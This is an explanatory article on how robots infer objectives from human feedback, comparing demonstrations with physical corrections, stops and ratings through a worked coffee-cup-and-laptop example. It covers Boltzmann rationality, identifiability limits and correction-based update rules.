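# What Corrections Reveal About an Agent's Objective That Demonstrations Cannot

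## Learned and intended objectives, and four ways of giving feedback

Reward learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, infers from human behaviour what it should aim for. Alternatively, a programmer can write the aim down as a reward function, a rule that scores every course of behaviour, with higher scores for better behaviour, but such hand-written rules often leave out something that matters. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of inferring an objective from good behaviour to control theory in the 1960s. The idea entered artificial intelligence around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers began with expert demonstrations and have since added physical corrections, stop buttons, ratings and several other signals. These do not all provide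 the same evidence about what a person wants.

### A cup, a table and a laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table with a closed laptop on it. The arm's owner wants the cup kept low and away from the laptop. The example borrows from the experiments in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), where people pushed a real arm that started with a wrong objective. *Sources of human feedback*, a set of lecture slides from Intent Robotics Lab, covers an earlier version of that work and lists three tasks for the study's ten participants: keep the cup upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it from passing over the laptop. The numbers below are illustrative.

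A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, in this case one complete motion of the arm. Suppose that every motion takes ten time steps. Features are measurable aspects of a trajectory, and three of them matter for the cup: its height at each step (as a fraction of half a metre), whether it is above the laptop at that step (1 or 0), and how far it travels during the step (in decimetres). Adding each feature up over the ten steps gives three totals, written Φ(ξ) for a trajectory ξ. The weights, w, are numbers for how much each total counts. The reward of a trajectory is then a weighted sum:

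R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = (height weight × height) + (laptop weight × laptop) + (length weight × length)

Losey and colleagues use the same linear form but add a penalty for the human's effort in pushing. Suppose the owner's weights are −1 for height, −2 for the laptop and −1 for length. The agent has learned +1, 0 and −1, perhaps because someone trained it on a cluttered table where it made sense to lift things high. Four trajectories are enough to show the difference.

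| Trajectory | Height | Laptop | Length | Reward under the owner's weights | Reward under the agent's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, straight across | 6 | 4 | 10 | −24 | −4 |
| Low, straight across | 2 | 4 | 10 | −20 | −8 |
| High, around the laptop | 6 | 0 | 13 | −19 | −7 |
| Low, around the laptop | 2 | 0 | 13 | −15 | −11 |

The agent picks the trajectory with the highest reward under its own weights, so it carries the cup high and straight over the laptop. This is the worst of the four trajectories for the owner.

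### Two hidden objectives

The intended objective is the reward function the human wants the agent to pursue. The learned objective is the one the agent has inferred and acts on. Losey and colleagues treat the weights of the intended reward function as a hidden part of the world's state. Only the human has access to these weights, which differ between people and can change from one day to the next. The agent plans from an estimate of them and revises it when the human does something informative.

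The learned objective is also hidden, but from the human. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what its teacher thinks it has learned. Watching the robot closes only part of that gap. Suppose the agent had learned a weight of −1 for the laptop instead of the owner's −2, and had the other two weights right. It would take the low path around the laptop, and the owner would see nothing to object to. On a second table, where the detour adds seven decimetres instead of three, the same agent would carry the cup over the laptop, while the owner would still want the detour.

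The learned and intended objectives diverge when they differ in a way that would change the preferred behaviour in some situation. Doubling all the weights does not create a divergence, because the ranking of trajectories stays the same.

People can be more or less ignorant of what a robot has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) reports online studies in which 50 participants could correctly tell from a robot's questions what it had and had not learned. But an arm that only carries cups asks no questions, so its owner can judge only from its motion.

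### The four kinds of feedback in the example

The owner can give a demonstration by taking hold of the arm before it starts and guiding the cup along the whole low path around the laptop. Or the owner can give a correction by letting the arm set off on its high, straight path and pushing it down towards the table on the way. The correction leaves the agent with two trajectories, the one it had planned and the better one. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two types of feedback by whether they depend on a particular trajectory of the agent's. A demonstration does not, whereas a correction is an improvement on a given trajectory.

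An intervention is the decision to stop the agent or take over at a certain moment, such as by pressing a stop button as the cup nears the laptop. A correction may or may not follow. The push in the example contains both an intervention and a correction, because the owner decided to act at that moment and then moved the cup somewhere better. Finally, the owner can give a scalar evaluation by watching the whole motion and giving it three points out of ten, or by pressing a minus key.

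Each of these four kinds of feedback is incomplete. In *MAVRL*, a method for learning one reward function from several kinds of feedback, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) note that demonstrations cover few situations, that a stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been better, and that ratings rank trajectories but don't record how strongly the person prefers one to another. The literature also covers comparisons, in which the person says which of two trajectories is better. Comparisons are the simplest kind to model, so they are convenient to measure the other four against.

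### Choice sets and groundings

A reward function applies directly to a guided motion, but not to a push or a button press. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed a common model of feedback that many later papers have adopted. The model treats every piece of feedback as a choice, described by a choice set and a grounding. The choice set is the options from which the human is assumed to have picked. The grounding is a rule that translates each option into a trajectory of the agent, or a probability distribution over trajectories, so that the agent can compute the option's reward.

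| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | All possible trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | All pushes the human could have given at that moment | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to follow the push |
| Stop | Stop, or do nothing | The motion so far and then standing still, or the planned motion |
| Praise or punishment | Plus or minus | The agent's trajectory for plus, the one the human expected for minus |
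| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |

The options are explicit in a comparison but mostly implicit in the other rows. For example, nobody shows the owner a list of possible pushes. Jeon and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the human searches a set of options too large to display, and also as a risk, because the agent may assume the wrong set and draw the wrong conclusion.

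The table also shows the main structural difference between demonstrations and the other three kinds of feedback. Nothing in the first row, for demonstrations, depends on what the agent was doing. For corrections, stops and praise, the grounding depends on the agent's own trajectory, which the learned objective produced. The human still chooses by the intended objective alone, but in response to that particular behaviour, so the choice gives evidence about a place where the two objectives may differ.

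Some kinds of feedback fit the scheme less well than others. A score from one to ten does not obviously correspond to any trajectory, and Baur and colleagues use a separate statistical model for ratings.

### How reliably people choose

Given a choice set C and a grounding ψ, Jeon and colleagues assume that the human picks option c with a probability that rises exponentially with its reward:

P(c | w) = exp(β · R(ψ(c))) / sum over all c′ in C of exp(β · R(ψ(c′)))

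When an option grounds to a distribution over trajectories, the expected reward replaces R. The assumption is called Boltzmann rationality. The parameter β represents how reliable the chooser is. At β = 0, every option is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If β = 0.5 and the owner can choose only among the four trajectories in the table, the owner demonstrates the low detour with probability 0.81.

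Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from the idea that people settle for good enough. If we fix the average amount by which a person's choices fall short of the best reward, and assume nothing else about how they choose, the distribution with the highest entropy (the least additional structure) is the Boltzmann distribution. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the same form from axioms. The central axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that how much likelier one option is than another not depend on what else is available.

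Neither argument is evidence about how people actually choose, and Pitis presents the axioms as rules for designing agents. The axiom is also well known to handle near-duplicates badly. If the list of four trajectories contained ten versions of the high detour, a millimetre apart, the formula would give the low detour a probability of 0.41, down from 0.81, even though the owner's tastes had not changed. A robot arm can follow any number of almost identical paths, so whoever writes down the choice set has to decide which of them count as different, and that decision affects the probabilities.

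In practice, researchers mostly set β by convention. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper about training language models on human preferences, describes Boltzmann rationality as the standard model and says β is usually fixed. Ghosal and colleagues argue for measuring β separately for each kind of feedback, since answering a comparison may be much easier than steering a robot arm with many joints.

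Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so, as Pitis points out, we can infer only the product of β and the scale of the reward from choices. We therefore have to fix one of the two by hand. In the cup example, setting the length weight to −1 fixes the scale of the reward and gives the other weights a concrete meaning. For instance, a laptop weight of −2 means that one step above the laptop is as bad as two extra decimetres of travel.

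### From choices to beliefs

Each choice is an observation, and the agent can update its beliefs about the weights by Bayes' rule:

P(w | c) ∝ P(c | w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the agent's belief about the weights before the feedback, and P(w | c) is its belief afterwards. To combine several pieces of feedback, whether of the same kind or different kinds, the agent multiplies their probabilities. This assumes that the pieces are independent given the weights.

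In this example, the agent is uncertain only about the height weight. It gives probability 0.8 to +1, its current estimate, and 0.2 to −1, the true weight. The owner pushes the cup down from the high straight path to the low one, and the agent treats this as a choice between those two paths. With β = 0.5, the owner would choose the low path with probability 0.88 if the weight were −1, and 0.12 if it were +1. The agent therefore raises its probability for −1 from 0.2 to 0.65. A second similar push raises it to 0.93.

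If the agent had assumed β = 2, the first push alone would have raised its confidence to 0.999. That is efficient if the owner meant to push the arm, but if the owner bumped into it, the agent has become almost certain because of an accident. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a human makes a suboptimal choice, the probability that the model assigns to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. Overestimating β also did more damage than underestimating it in their simulations, and they advise erring on the low side.

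At the far end lies a perfectly reliable human, with β going to infinity. The probabilities then turn into plain requirements: the chosen option must have at least as high a reward as every other option in the choice set. With linear rewards, each requirement is an inequality on the weights,

w · (Φ(preferred trajectory) − Φ(rejected trajectory)) ≥ 0

and Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this form to put demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops on one footing. For the downward push it reduces to "the height weight is at most zero". The agent learns nothing about the laptop, because both paths spend equally long above it. The inequalities are easy to work with, but they are unforgiving, since a single mistaken choice can exclude the intended objective for good.

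### Measuring how much a piece of feedback reveals

The feasible set contains every objective consistent with the feedback received. Its volume is a natural measure of the remaining ambiguity. Larian and colleagues compute this volume over weight vectors of length at most one, because it would be infinite without a bound.

In the cup example, suppose the height and laptop weights can each be anywhere from −3 to 3, so the possible pairs form a square with an area of 36. The downward push cuts this area to 18. If a demonstration of the low detour means that it is the best of the four trajectories, then the height weight must be at most 0 and the laptop weight at most −0.75, which leaves an area of 6.75.

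Now suppose that the owner pushes the arm from the high straight path all the way onto that same low detour, and the agent concludes only that the new path is better than the old one. The remaining area is about 13.8. The final trajectory is the same in both cases, but the feasible set is twice as large here because the agent assumed a different choice set. Published models also differ in the choice set they assume. Larian and colleagues compare a corrected trajectory only with the original, whereas Jeon and colleagues compare a push with every other push the human might have given.

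Jeon and colleagues show how a feasible set shrinks, using a simulated arm that trades off efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person. They began with 1,371 candidate weight vectors. A designer first supplied a rough reward function that worked in two training scenes. Many candidates agreed with it there but produced quite different motions in two test scenes. One improved trajectory removed a group of candidates that sacrificed too much efficiency to stay near the table. After one further comparison, more than one candidate remained, but all of them produced the right motion in all four scenes.

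Volume is an imperfect guide to behaviour because it counts differences between weights whether or not they affect what the agent does. Researchers often report regret as well. Regret is how much reward, measured by the intended objective, the agent loses by acting on the learned one.

Choosing questions by the volume they remove can also work badly when people make mistakes in their answers. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) describe a robot that has to learn how fast to move, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. The question that best halves the range is whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, and hardly anyone could answer it. They also prove that a popular method of choosing questions by expected volume removed gives its top score to a pair of identical trajectories.

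Their alternative is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the intended objective from one piece of feedback. Uncertainty in this sense is entropy, measured in bits: one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In symbols, with H for entropy,

information gain = H(w) − expected value of H(w | c)

The gain also equals the agent's uncertainty about what the human will answer minus the human's own uncertainty when answering. A good question is therefore one whose answer the agent cannot predict but the human finds easy to give. For the choice between the high and low straight paths, with the beliefs above and β = 0.5, the two terms are 0.844 and 0.527 bits, so the gain is 0.317 bits. For a choice between the two low paths, the gain is zero because the height weight does not affect the answer.

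Information gain is an average over the answers the human might give, and a single answer can leave the agent less certain. The downward push contradicted what the agent had believed and moved its belief a long way towards the truth, but it also raised the agent's uncertainty about the height weight from 0.72 bits to 0.94. Ghosal and colleagues define information gain by how far the belief moves (the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old), rather than by how much uncertainty falls. The two definitions agree on average, but for this push theirs gives a gain of 0.68 bits, while the other gives a loss of 0.21.

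## What a demonstration says and what it leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrated trajectory has at least as high a reward as every other trajectory the person could have shown from the same start. In the cup example, the owner guides the arm along the low path around the laptop rather than along any of three alternatives, each of which gives one inequality. The length weight is −1, as before.

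| Rejected trajectory | Demonstration minus rejected (height, laptop, length) | What follows for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| High, straight across | −4, −4, +3 | height + laptop ≤ −0.75 |
| Low, straight across | 0, −4, +3 | laptop ≤ −0.75 |
| High, around the laptop | −4, 0, 0 | height ≤ 0 |

The first inequality follows from the other two, which together give the same feasible set as before. A real arm has far more than four possible trajectories, and each supplies an inequality, though most are redundant.

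A single demonstration can provide information about several features at once. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent has to reach a goal near a rug. One demonstration rules out any objective that favours walking on the rug, favours dirtying it or makes the goal unattractive. A correction in the same grid teaches the agent nothing about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

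Nobody can list all the trajectories of an arm, and people do not guide it perfectly. Many methods therefore use the Boltzmann model and search for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The agent starts with some weights and calculates the average feature totals it would expect from a person with those weights. It then raises each weight whose demonstrated total is above the expected one, lowers each weight whose demonstrated total is below it, and repeats. With the agent's original weights (+1, 0 and −1) and β = 0.5, the expected totals over the four trajectories are 5.5 for height, 3.3 for the laptop and 10.5 for length. The demonstration has 2, 0 and 13. The agent therefore lowers its height and laptop weights and, unless the length weight is fixed, penalizes length less.

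### Objectives that fit the same demonstrations

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal and found that it is large. Whatever the behaviour, the set includes the reward function whose weights are all zero, because it gives every trajectory the same reward and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0.

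Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This margin can grow without limit if the rewards can, so lecture slides from Brown University (2024) cap the rewards and optionally add a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. This yields a single answer, but that answer depends on the rule chosen. If the height and laptop weights must lie between −3 and 3, maximising the total margin over the three alternatives sets both to −3, whereas the owner's weights are −1 and −2. On a table where the detour adds ten decimetres, the agent would still go around the laptop, but the owner would not.

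The Boltzmann model handles the zero reward better. With zero reward, all four trajectories are equally likely, so the probability that someone demonstrates the low detour three times in a row is 0.016, compared with 0.54 under the owner's weights. Repeated demonstrations therefore make the zero reward steadily less plausible, but they still do not determine the overall scale of the weights.

Reward shaping is harder to get rid of. Suppose that the owner's reward function also included a bonus of 5 for crossing the middle of the table and a penalty of 5 for arriving at the far side. Every trajectory that completes the task collects both, so all the totals stay the same. In general, shaping gives each state s a number p(s), its potential, and adds

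γ · p(s′) − p(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ says how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 1 the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only the difference between the last state and the first. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that shaping never changes the best behaviour. Apart from shaping and positive rescaling, any other change to the reward function may do so, unless one assumes more about the environment.

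The Boltzmann model removes the ambiguity caused by the zero reward, but not the ambiguity caused by shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that two reward functions that differ only by shaping predict the same choices with the same probabilities, mistakes included, so no number of demonstrations in one environment can tell them apart.

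### Features that vary together

Demonstrations also fail to separate features that always change together. In the cup example, the trajectories that avoid the laptop all spend four fewer steps above it and are three decimetres longer than those that don't. Adding 3 to the laptop weight and 4 to the length weight therefore raises the reward of all four trajectories by the same amount, 52. The owner's weights of −1, −2 and −1 become −1, +1 and +3, the weights of someone who likes holding coffee over a laptop and enjoys long journeys. This person would demonstrate the low detour exactly as often as the owner does.

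Fixing the length weight at −1 hid this problem because it built in the assumption that the owner dislikes long trajectories. A larger choice set would have exposed the problem, because the strange objective gives an even higher reward to a low path that wanders above the laptop for 13 decimetres. If the agent counts that path among the options, the demonstration of the detour rules out the strange objective.

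In practice, the misleading feature is often something in the background. *CUPID* (2025), a study of how to select training data for robots, includes a bookshelf task in which the robot should pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls were more common in front of a white background. The trained robot succeeded in only 44% of trials with that background, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which covers the same experiment. It often pulled horizontally and brought the upper book down. Success rose to 84% after the researchers identified the demonstrations behind the failures and rebalanced the data. This robot copied actions rather than inferring a reward function, but its data had the same kind of ambiguity.

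Rebalancing works only if some demonstrations break the correlation. Otherwise, as *CIVIL* (2025) points out, the robot cannot tell which of two correlated things caused the person's actions, however many demonstrations it receives. *CIVIL* has people mark the relevant objects and describe in words what matters.

Corrections can also leave the objective ambiguous. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) tested several models on an ambiguous scene with a cup and a laptop. When given only corrections of the robot's motion, all of the models tied the feature to the area where the laptop and the cup had started, instead of learning that the laptop itself was what mattered.

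### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether an ambiguity is harmless. It is harmless if every change to the reward function that makes no difference to the data also makes no difference to what the agent will do with the reward function. In that case, the agent can safely pick any reward function that fits the data.

By this test, demonstrations are good enough for an agent that will plan in the same environment, because any reward function that fits them leads to optimal behaviour there. This holds whether the demonstrator is optimal or noisy in one of the two standard ways. The result assumes unlimited data and a demonstrator who follows the assumed model. In the optimal case, it also assumes that the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, so a reward of zero everywhere fits only a demonstrator who sometimes takes every available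 action. Optimal demonstrations still do not determine how the suboptimal alternatives rank.

Optimal demonstrations also leave gaps, because they never reach some states. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in those states is almost unconstrained, as long as going there would not be better than staying on the optimal path. This does not matter to an agent that stays on that path, but an agent that gets knocked off it has little information about what to do next.

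The guarantee no longer holds when the setting changes, and the change can be quite ordinary. The demonstration of the low detour shows only that the laptop weight is between −3 and −0.75. On the second table, where the detour adds seven decimetres, an agent goes around the laptop only if the weight is below −1.75. With a weight from the other 44% of the feasible set, the agent would carry the coffee over the laptop, against the owner's wishes.

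Shaping is harmless on its own but can become harmful if the agent discounts the future differently from the demonstrator. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) gives an example with three states, in which an agent can go from the first to the third directly or through the second. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9, and shaping adds 90 for entering the second state and subtracts 100 for leaving it. Discounted back to the start, these come to 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so the demonstrator's behaviour does not reveal them. An agent with a discount factor of 0.8 gets 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10, so it may take the longer route for a bonus the demonstrator never cared about.

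A change in the environment's dynamics, meaning how actions affect the world, can do even more damage. In another of Skalse's examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where stepping right takes it right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 point for each outcome. Another (with numbers adapted here) gives 5 for up and right and −1 for each of the others. Both average 1 point, so a demonstrator would step right just as readily under either. On a dry floor, stepping right always takes the agent straight right, which earns 1 point under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

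Skalse proves that however slightly the discount factor or the dynamics change, some reward function fits the demonstrations perfectly and is as wrong as possible in the new setting. But these are worst cases over all conceivable reward functions, including ones with enormous bonuses that happen to cancel. The result for dynamics also needs rewards that depend on which state an action leads to. Skalse and colleagues note that this ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, although some shaping usually remains. Robot studies mostly use features of the state, such as the distance to a laptop, so the slippery grid is probably too pessimistic for them.

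Demonstrations in more than one setting can remove much of the remaining ambiguity about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics are enough to resolve it. The agent first asks for demonstrations under each available set of dynamics. Once its estimate is reliable, it asks for them where they would add the most information. It learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the comparison methods. The approach suits a laboratory where changing an object's mass or friction costs less than paying a skilled person for another demonstration. It assumes that the agent knows which features matter and how noisy the expert is, and its error grows if the expert departs from the assumed model.

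### Features that people leave out

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator cares about the same things throughout and shows all of them, but real people often do not. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. This person also cares about the distance to a nearby laptop, but controlling everything at once is difficult, so the distance varies from one demonstration to the next. A standard learner would conclude that it is unimportant. The layout may also make a feature hard to demonstrate, for instance if an obstacle sits at the edge of the workspace.

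Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own β, which represents how much care the person takes over that feature. The probability of a demonstration then depends only on the product of β and weight for each feature. A laptop weight of −2 with β = 0.5 predicts the same behaviour as a weight of −20 with β = 0.05, and if β is zero, the weight could be anything. The agent could learn the ratios between the weights if all features shared one β, but with separate βs it can't learn even those without other evidence of what the person was attending to.

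Their method looks for that evidence in how much each feature varies across demonstrations. A feature the demonstrator attends to should vary little. How little depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible subset of features and recorded the typical variances. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records and picks the most probable set of neglected features. Beforehand, a language model removes features that few people would care about, such as the distance to a fork.

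High variance alone cannot show whether the demonstrator neglected a feature or is indifferent to it, so the robot names the uncertain feature and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. When it learns from them, it assigns a high β to the named feature and a low β to the others, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one of four features and then received up to five targeted ones. It recovered the intended reward better than robots that asked about random features. The advantage persisted when two features were missing, though its size varied. Height above the table was unusual because the learned objective already did well when demonstrators had ignored it. This happened because trajectories that were good on the other three features were also good on height.

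### A test with real demonstrators

Simulated people attend to whatever the robot names, so Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 participants and a real Franka arm. They told everyone the four goals: keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it away from electronics and from people. Each participant taught the robot under three conditions, in varying order. After a practice round, participants gave six demonstrations per condition, three in a task where the robot was missing the distance to people and three where it was missing the distance to the laptop, for a total of 216.

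To measure reward recovery, the researchers added each participant's demonstrations for a task to a fixed initial set and learned a reward function from them. They used the true reward, which weights the four goals equally, to score the trajectories selected using the learned function. The results below are average changes in the normalised score, each with a standard error of 0.005.

| Condition | Before the demonstrations | Change in score |
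|---|---|---|
| Unguided | The robot only asked the person to show it the task | −0.018 |
| Rollout | The robot first carried out the task according to its learned objective | −0.016 |
| Explanation | The robot named the feature it was uncertain about | +0.021 |

Explanation did significantly better than the other two conditions (p < 0.001 for both), in which extra demonstrations made the learned objective slightly worse on average. The gain from explanation is small in absolute terms, and the setup was favourable to the method because the robot always named the right feature.

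Much of the gain seems to come from how the robot interprets the demonstrations, and the demonstrations themselves account for only part of it, if any. In the main comparison, the separate β values applied only to the explanation condition, where the robot had reason to believe it knew what the person was attending to. Without those values, the same demonstrations gave a change of −0.017, about as bad as the other conditions. When all three conditions used them, explanation still did best, but the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), and 12 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

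After an explanation, people did relax on the features that the robot had not named, and the values of those features varied more across participants. But the named feature also varied more, and its average hardly moved. Merker and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguous request. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. Participants did not find explanation significantly less demanding or clearly prefer it. Five chose it as their favourite, five chose rollout and two chose unguided teaching.

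In the rollout condition, a demonstration is close to a correction, since the person sees what the robot would do and then shows it something better. This did not help, and the result was indistinguishable from unguided teaching (p = 0.966). One reason is that people often misread the robot's problem. In 9 of 24 cases they reported emphasising only features other than the missing one, compared with 4 in the unguided condition and 1 after an explanation.

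The other reason is that the learning method used the new motion as an ordinary demonstration and never compared it with the robot's own trajectory. The study therefore tested whether watching a robot makes people better demonstrators, not how much an agent could learn from the two trajectories together. One participant who preferred the rollout found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory". That person was in effect giving corrections, but the learning method didn't take into account what they had left unchanged.

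## How a physical correction becomes evidence about an objective

Small changes to an existing motion are most useful to a learner that keeps both motions and compares them. Losey and colleagues built such a learner for a robot arm that people push as it moves. Arms that work near people mostly use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as though a spring and a damper tied it to its planned path. The arm gives way to a push and then returns to the plan, so anyone who dislikes the plan has to keep pushing. Losey and colleagues assume instead that people usually push because the robot is doing something wrong, and their robot changes its objective during the task.

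### From a push to a new plan

The arm registers a push as extra torque at its joints. The torque indicates where the person wants one point of the path to go, but the robot needs a whole trajectory to compare with its plan. It fills in the rest by trajectory deformation. Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, had a single force reshape a stretch of the path ahead, with no jump in the forces the person feels at either end of the stretch. In the version that Losey and colleagues use,

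deformed trajectory = planned trajectory + μ · A⁻¹ · u

The vector u lists the person's force at every time step and is zero except at the moment of the push. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A⁻¹ spreads the bend over the neighbouring points. Without this matrix, only the pushed point would move and the path would have a spike. The researchers choose A so that the two ends stay in place and the velocities along the path change as little as possible. On a path with seven points, a push that lowers the middle one by 15 centimetres lowers the two points beside it by 10 and the next two by 5.

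In the 2017 work, the arm followed the deformed path and rejoined its old plan after a fixed interval. People using a haptic device applied less force and moved better than with impedance control alone, but the robot learned nothing it could use elsewhere. Losey and colleagues treat the deformed path as evidence of what the person wants. The robot calculates the features of the planned and deformed trajectories and changes its weights according to the difference.

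It is convenient here to write the objective as a cost, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped, so a positive weight means that the robot should keep the feature low. With θ for the cost weights, the rule is

θ(new) = θ(old) − α · (Φ(after the push) − Φ(before the push))

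If the push lowered a feature's value, the weight of that feature goes up, with α as the step size. The robot then plans the trajectory with the lowest cost under the new weights and follows it until the next push.

After a push, the robot replans from the start of the motion, even though it is already partway through. If it planned from wherever the push had left it, the arm would never resist, and resistance is one of the few signs a person has of what the robot plans to do next.

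### A push that changes two weights

Suppose that someone who minds the cup's height, but not the laptop, pushes the arm down. Both features are now averages over the whole motion and lie between 0 and 1. The push lowers the height from 0.6 to 0.3. It also moves the path slightly sideways, so the overlap with the laptop falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With α = 2 and both weights starting at zero,

height weight = 0 − 2 × (0.3 − 0.6) = 0.6

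laptop weight = 0 − 2 × (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.2

The second weight has changed even though the person meant to correct only the height. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Even a weight as small as 0.2 can change the plan. Suppose path length has a fixed weight of 1 and the arm can choose among four plans.

| Plan | Height | Laptop | Length | Cost before the push | Cost with weights 0.6 and 0.2 | Cost with weights 0.6 and 0 |
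|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, straight across | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Low, straight across | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| High, around the laptop | 0.6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Low, around the laptop | 0.2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Before the push, the robot takes the shortest path. Afterward, it goes low but also makes a detour that nobody asked for. To remove the detour, the person has to push the cup back over the laptop. A push that raises the overlap by 0.1 without changing the height would return the laptop weight to zero.

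### Why the robot's own plan is the reference point

The update rule follows from the Boltzmann model with a few further assumptions. Losey and colleagues subtract from the reward of the deformed trajectory a penalty, scaled by λ, for how far it departs from the plan, since pushing takes effort. To compute the probability of that trajectory exactly, the robot would have to sum over every trajectory that the person could have wanted. A standard approximation, Laplace's method, replaces the sum with a term that depends only on the robot's own plan. In terms of costs,

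P(after | before, θ) ≈ exp(−θ · (Φ(after) − Φ(before)) − λ · ‖after − before‖²)

The effort term does not contain θ, so it does not affect which weights are most probable. If the robot's initial belief about each weight is a bell curve with variance α, the most probable weights after the push are exactly those the update rule gives. The step size therefore represents how unsure the robot was about the weights before the push.

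The approximation turns a choice among all trajectories into a comparison between two. It is fast enough to run while someone is pushing the robot, but it loses some accuracy. In a simulation with two candidate objectives, the approximate method had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a robot that kept a full belief over both.

A demonstration has no such reference point, so the agent has to supply the alternatives itself. It could subtract the features of its own plan from those of the demonstration, as it does for a push, but the difference would mean less because the demonstrator was not responding to that plan. Suppose the person in the example had guided the arm from the start and happened to swing it wide, with a height of 0.3 and an overlap of 0.1. The rule would then give weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the larger weight would reflect a habit of movement.

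A push deforms the planned path but leaves some of its features unchanged. If the cup was upright in the plan and stays upright, the difference in that feature is zero and its weight stays the same. A robot that was right about most features can therefore stay right about them. Under this rule, an unchanged feature provides no evidence about the objective, not even that the person approves of that feature.

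The rule also has no test for whether the robot has learned enough. Ten identical pushes move the weights ten times as far as one, and learning ends when the person stops pushing, whatever the weights are by then.

### Updating one feature at a time

Losey and colleagues try to prevent unintended learning by assuming that people mean to change only one feature at any moment. The robot could calculate how changing each weight would alter the features of its best plan, then find which of these changes the push most resembles, but this takes too long during a push. They therefore assume that each weight mainly affects its own feature, so the robot only has to find the feature that changed most and update its weight. In the example, the height changed by 0.3 and the overlap by 0.1, so the weights become 0.6 and 0, and the robot takes the low, straight path.

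The rule needs features on comparable scales, because otherwise a feature measured in millimetres would always show the largest change. Losey and colleagues normalise theirs to be equally sensitive. The rule also fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had moved the features from (0.6, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.2), the robot would have learned about the laptop and not the height. The robot applies the rule again at every time step, so a person can still change two things in turn.

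In simulation, updating one weight at a time instead of all of them made no difference when the simulated person pushed perfectly. When the person tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it, they had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated all its weights, and 3.56 if it updated one at a time.

More recent work tries to avoid the guess. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* points out that dragging an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture. The paper's alternative is to replay the same motion while the person moves objects, until the motion becomes acceptable. Every feature of the motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain the edit. In the scene with a cup beside a laptop, corrections of the robot's motion had misled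 all the models. With edits, the model that received the gripper's position relative to each object as an input learned something close to the true feature, and the others did less well. Editing a scene cannot teach a robot to move more slowly, and because the researchers made all the edits themselves, it is not yet clear whether other people would find this a natural way to teach.

### Tests with people

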